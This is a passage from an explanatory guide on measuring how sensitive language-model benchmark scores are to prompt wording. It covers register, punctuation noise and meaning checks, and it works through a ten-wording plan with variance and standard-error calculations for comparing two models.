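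| Register | Replace "Please answer" with "Just answer" | Length, content and required answer format |

Register is the hardest feature to isolate, because polite prompts are usually longer and casual ones are often less precise. Most rewording changes both word choice and sentence structure, but *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested the two separately on 23 models. Some versions of a prompt had synonyms in the same sentence structure, and others had the same words in a new structure. The model that chose the synonyms also had to list every substitution, which makes the changes easier to check.

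*Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) varies the number of stray punctuation marks added to a question, from one to 20. This can show whether a model gets steadily worse or suddenly fails as marks are added. But with 20 marks, one question begins "(,Who(, .is the !richest", which almost nobody would write, so the highest numbers test a model's tolerance for damaged text more than its everyday reliability.

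Combining changes to a prompt makes the results hard to interpret. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions, and some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, much more than any single change did. The order of the two changes also affected the result.

#### Use more than one starting prompt

The same small change can raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. Mizrahi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on identifying the longer of two words. With an instruction that began "Compare the length of", putting quotation marks around the two words raised accuracy from 4% to 70%. With "Which word has a greater number of letters", the same change lowered it from 55% to 24%.

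The researchers chose these examples because the differences were large. A program scored the answers, so the effect may partly reflect how the quotation marks changed the phrasing of the model's reply. Still, an evaluator who tested only one of the instructions would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about quotation marks. It's better to make the same change in five or ten different prompts and average the effects.

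A test of tone also needs several wordings, because one polite sentence can't represent politeness in general. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses ten wordings for each of three tones, so the average for a tone doesn't depend on a single phrase. It also runs one wording with ten random seeds to estimate the noise. A tone matters only if it changes the results more than rewording the prompt in the same tone does, and more than rerunning the same prompt does.

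#### Checking the meaning

Evaluators also have to check that the changes don't alter the request. Romanou and colleagues had a judge model review 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark. For the riskiest changes, such as deleting small words, three experts reviewed another 35 examples. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the prompt still contained everything needed to answer.

This standard is looser than asking whether a careful reader would treat the two prompts as the same request. For a small study, the simplest check is to show people both prompts without the model's replies and ask whether they would answer them the same way. Reviewers who see the replies first may be tempted to blame the prompt for a wrong answer.

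### A plan for two models

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two models, A and B, works better for ordinary users on a 500-question benchmark. Before running the benchmark, the evaluator decides to report the average score over ten wordings, along with the lowest and highest scores. Based on the 2025 prompts, one of the ten wordings is polite and two are fragments. Two people check that all ten ask for the same thing and require the same answer format.

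In the pilot, both models answer 100 randomly chosen questions twice with every wording. In the main test, they answer the other 400 questions once with every wording.

| Stage | Calculation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 questions × 10 wordings × 2 runs × 2 models | 4,000 |
| Main test | 400 questions × 10 wordings × 1 run × 2 models | 8,000 |
| Total | | 12,000 |

If a judge model marks the answers, it needs another 12,000 calls.

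With the interaction and sampling variances assumed earlier, ten equally good wordings would still have scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points in the pilot. If the actual figure is 3.6 points, the real variation between wordings is roughly

$$\sqrt{3.6^2 - 2^2} \approx 3 \text{ points}$$

This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten wordings and 100 questions. But if the pilot shows little variation, the evaluator can divide the remaining questions among the ten wordings instead of asking every question in all ten. This reduces the main test from 8,000 calls to 800.

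Both models get the same questions in the same wordings, so the evaluator can compare them question by question, as Wang does. Suppose that A's lead over B varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that differences in which questions suit each model add a variance of 0.05, and that interaction and sampling add 0.12 for the two models together. Counting one run of each pairing, the standard error of the lead is

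$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02^2}{10} + \frac{0.05}{500} + \frac{0.12}{5{,}000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

With a single wording, it would be 2.7 points, so a 4-point lead would be weak evidence that A is better. With ten wordings, the same lead is strong evidence.

The published results might look like this:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten wordings | 74% | 70% |
| Lowest and highest wording | 69% to 78% | 64% to 74% |
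| Marks that differ between two wordings | 11% | 13% |
| Marks that differ between two runs of one wording | 7% | 9% |

The evaluator should also report that A leads by 4 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7, and state how many of the ten wordings A came first on. The interval extends slightly more than two standard errors on each side of the estimate because ten wordings give only a rough estimate of how much wording matters.

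The last two rows of the table show how often individual results change, which the average can hide. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, used a similar measure, the flip rate, and found that more accurate models were not always more stable when the wording changed. Comparing two runs of the same wording is also necessary, because some answers change even when the wording stays the same.

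Other people can repeat the test only if the evaluator also publishes the exact text of the ten prompts, the model versions and dates, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the token limit and the scoring method.

An evaluator limited to 1,000 calls should still use all ten wordings, applying each to 50 questions and keeping the same question-wording pairs for both models. Under the same assumptions, the standard error of the lead would be about 1.9 points, compared with 2.7 if all 1,000 calls used one wording.
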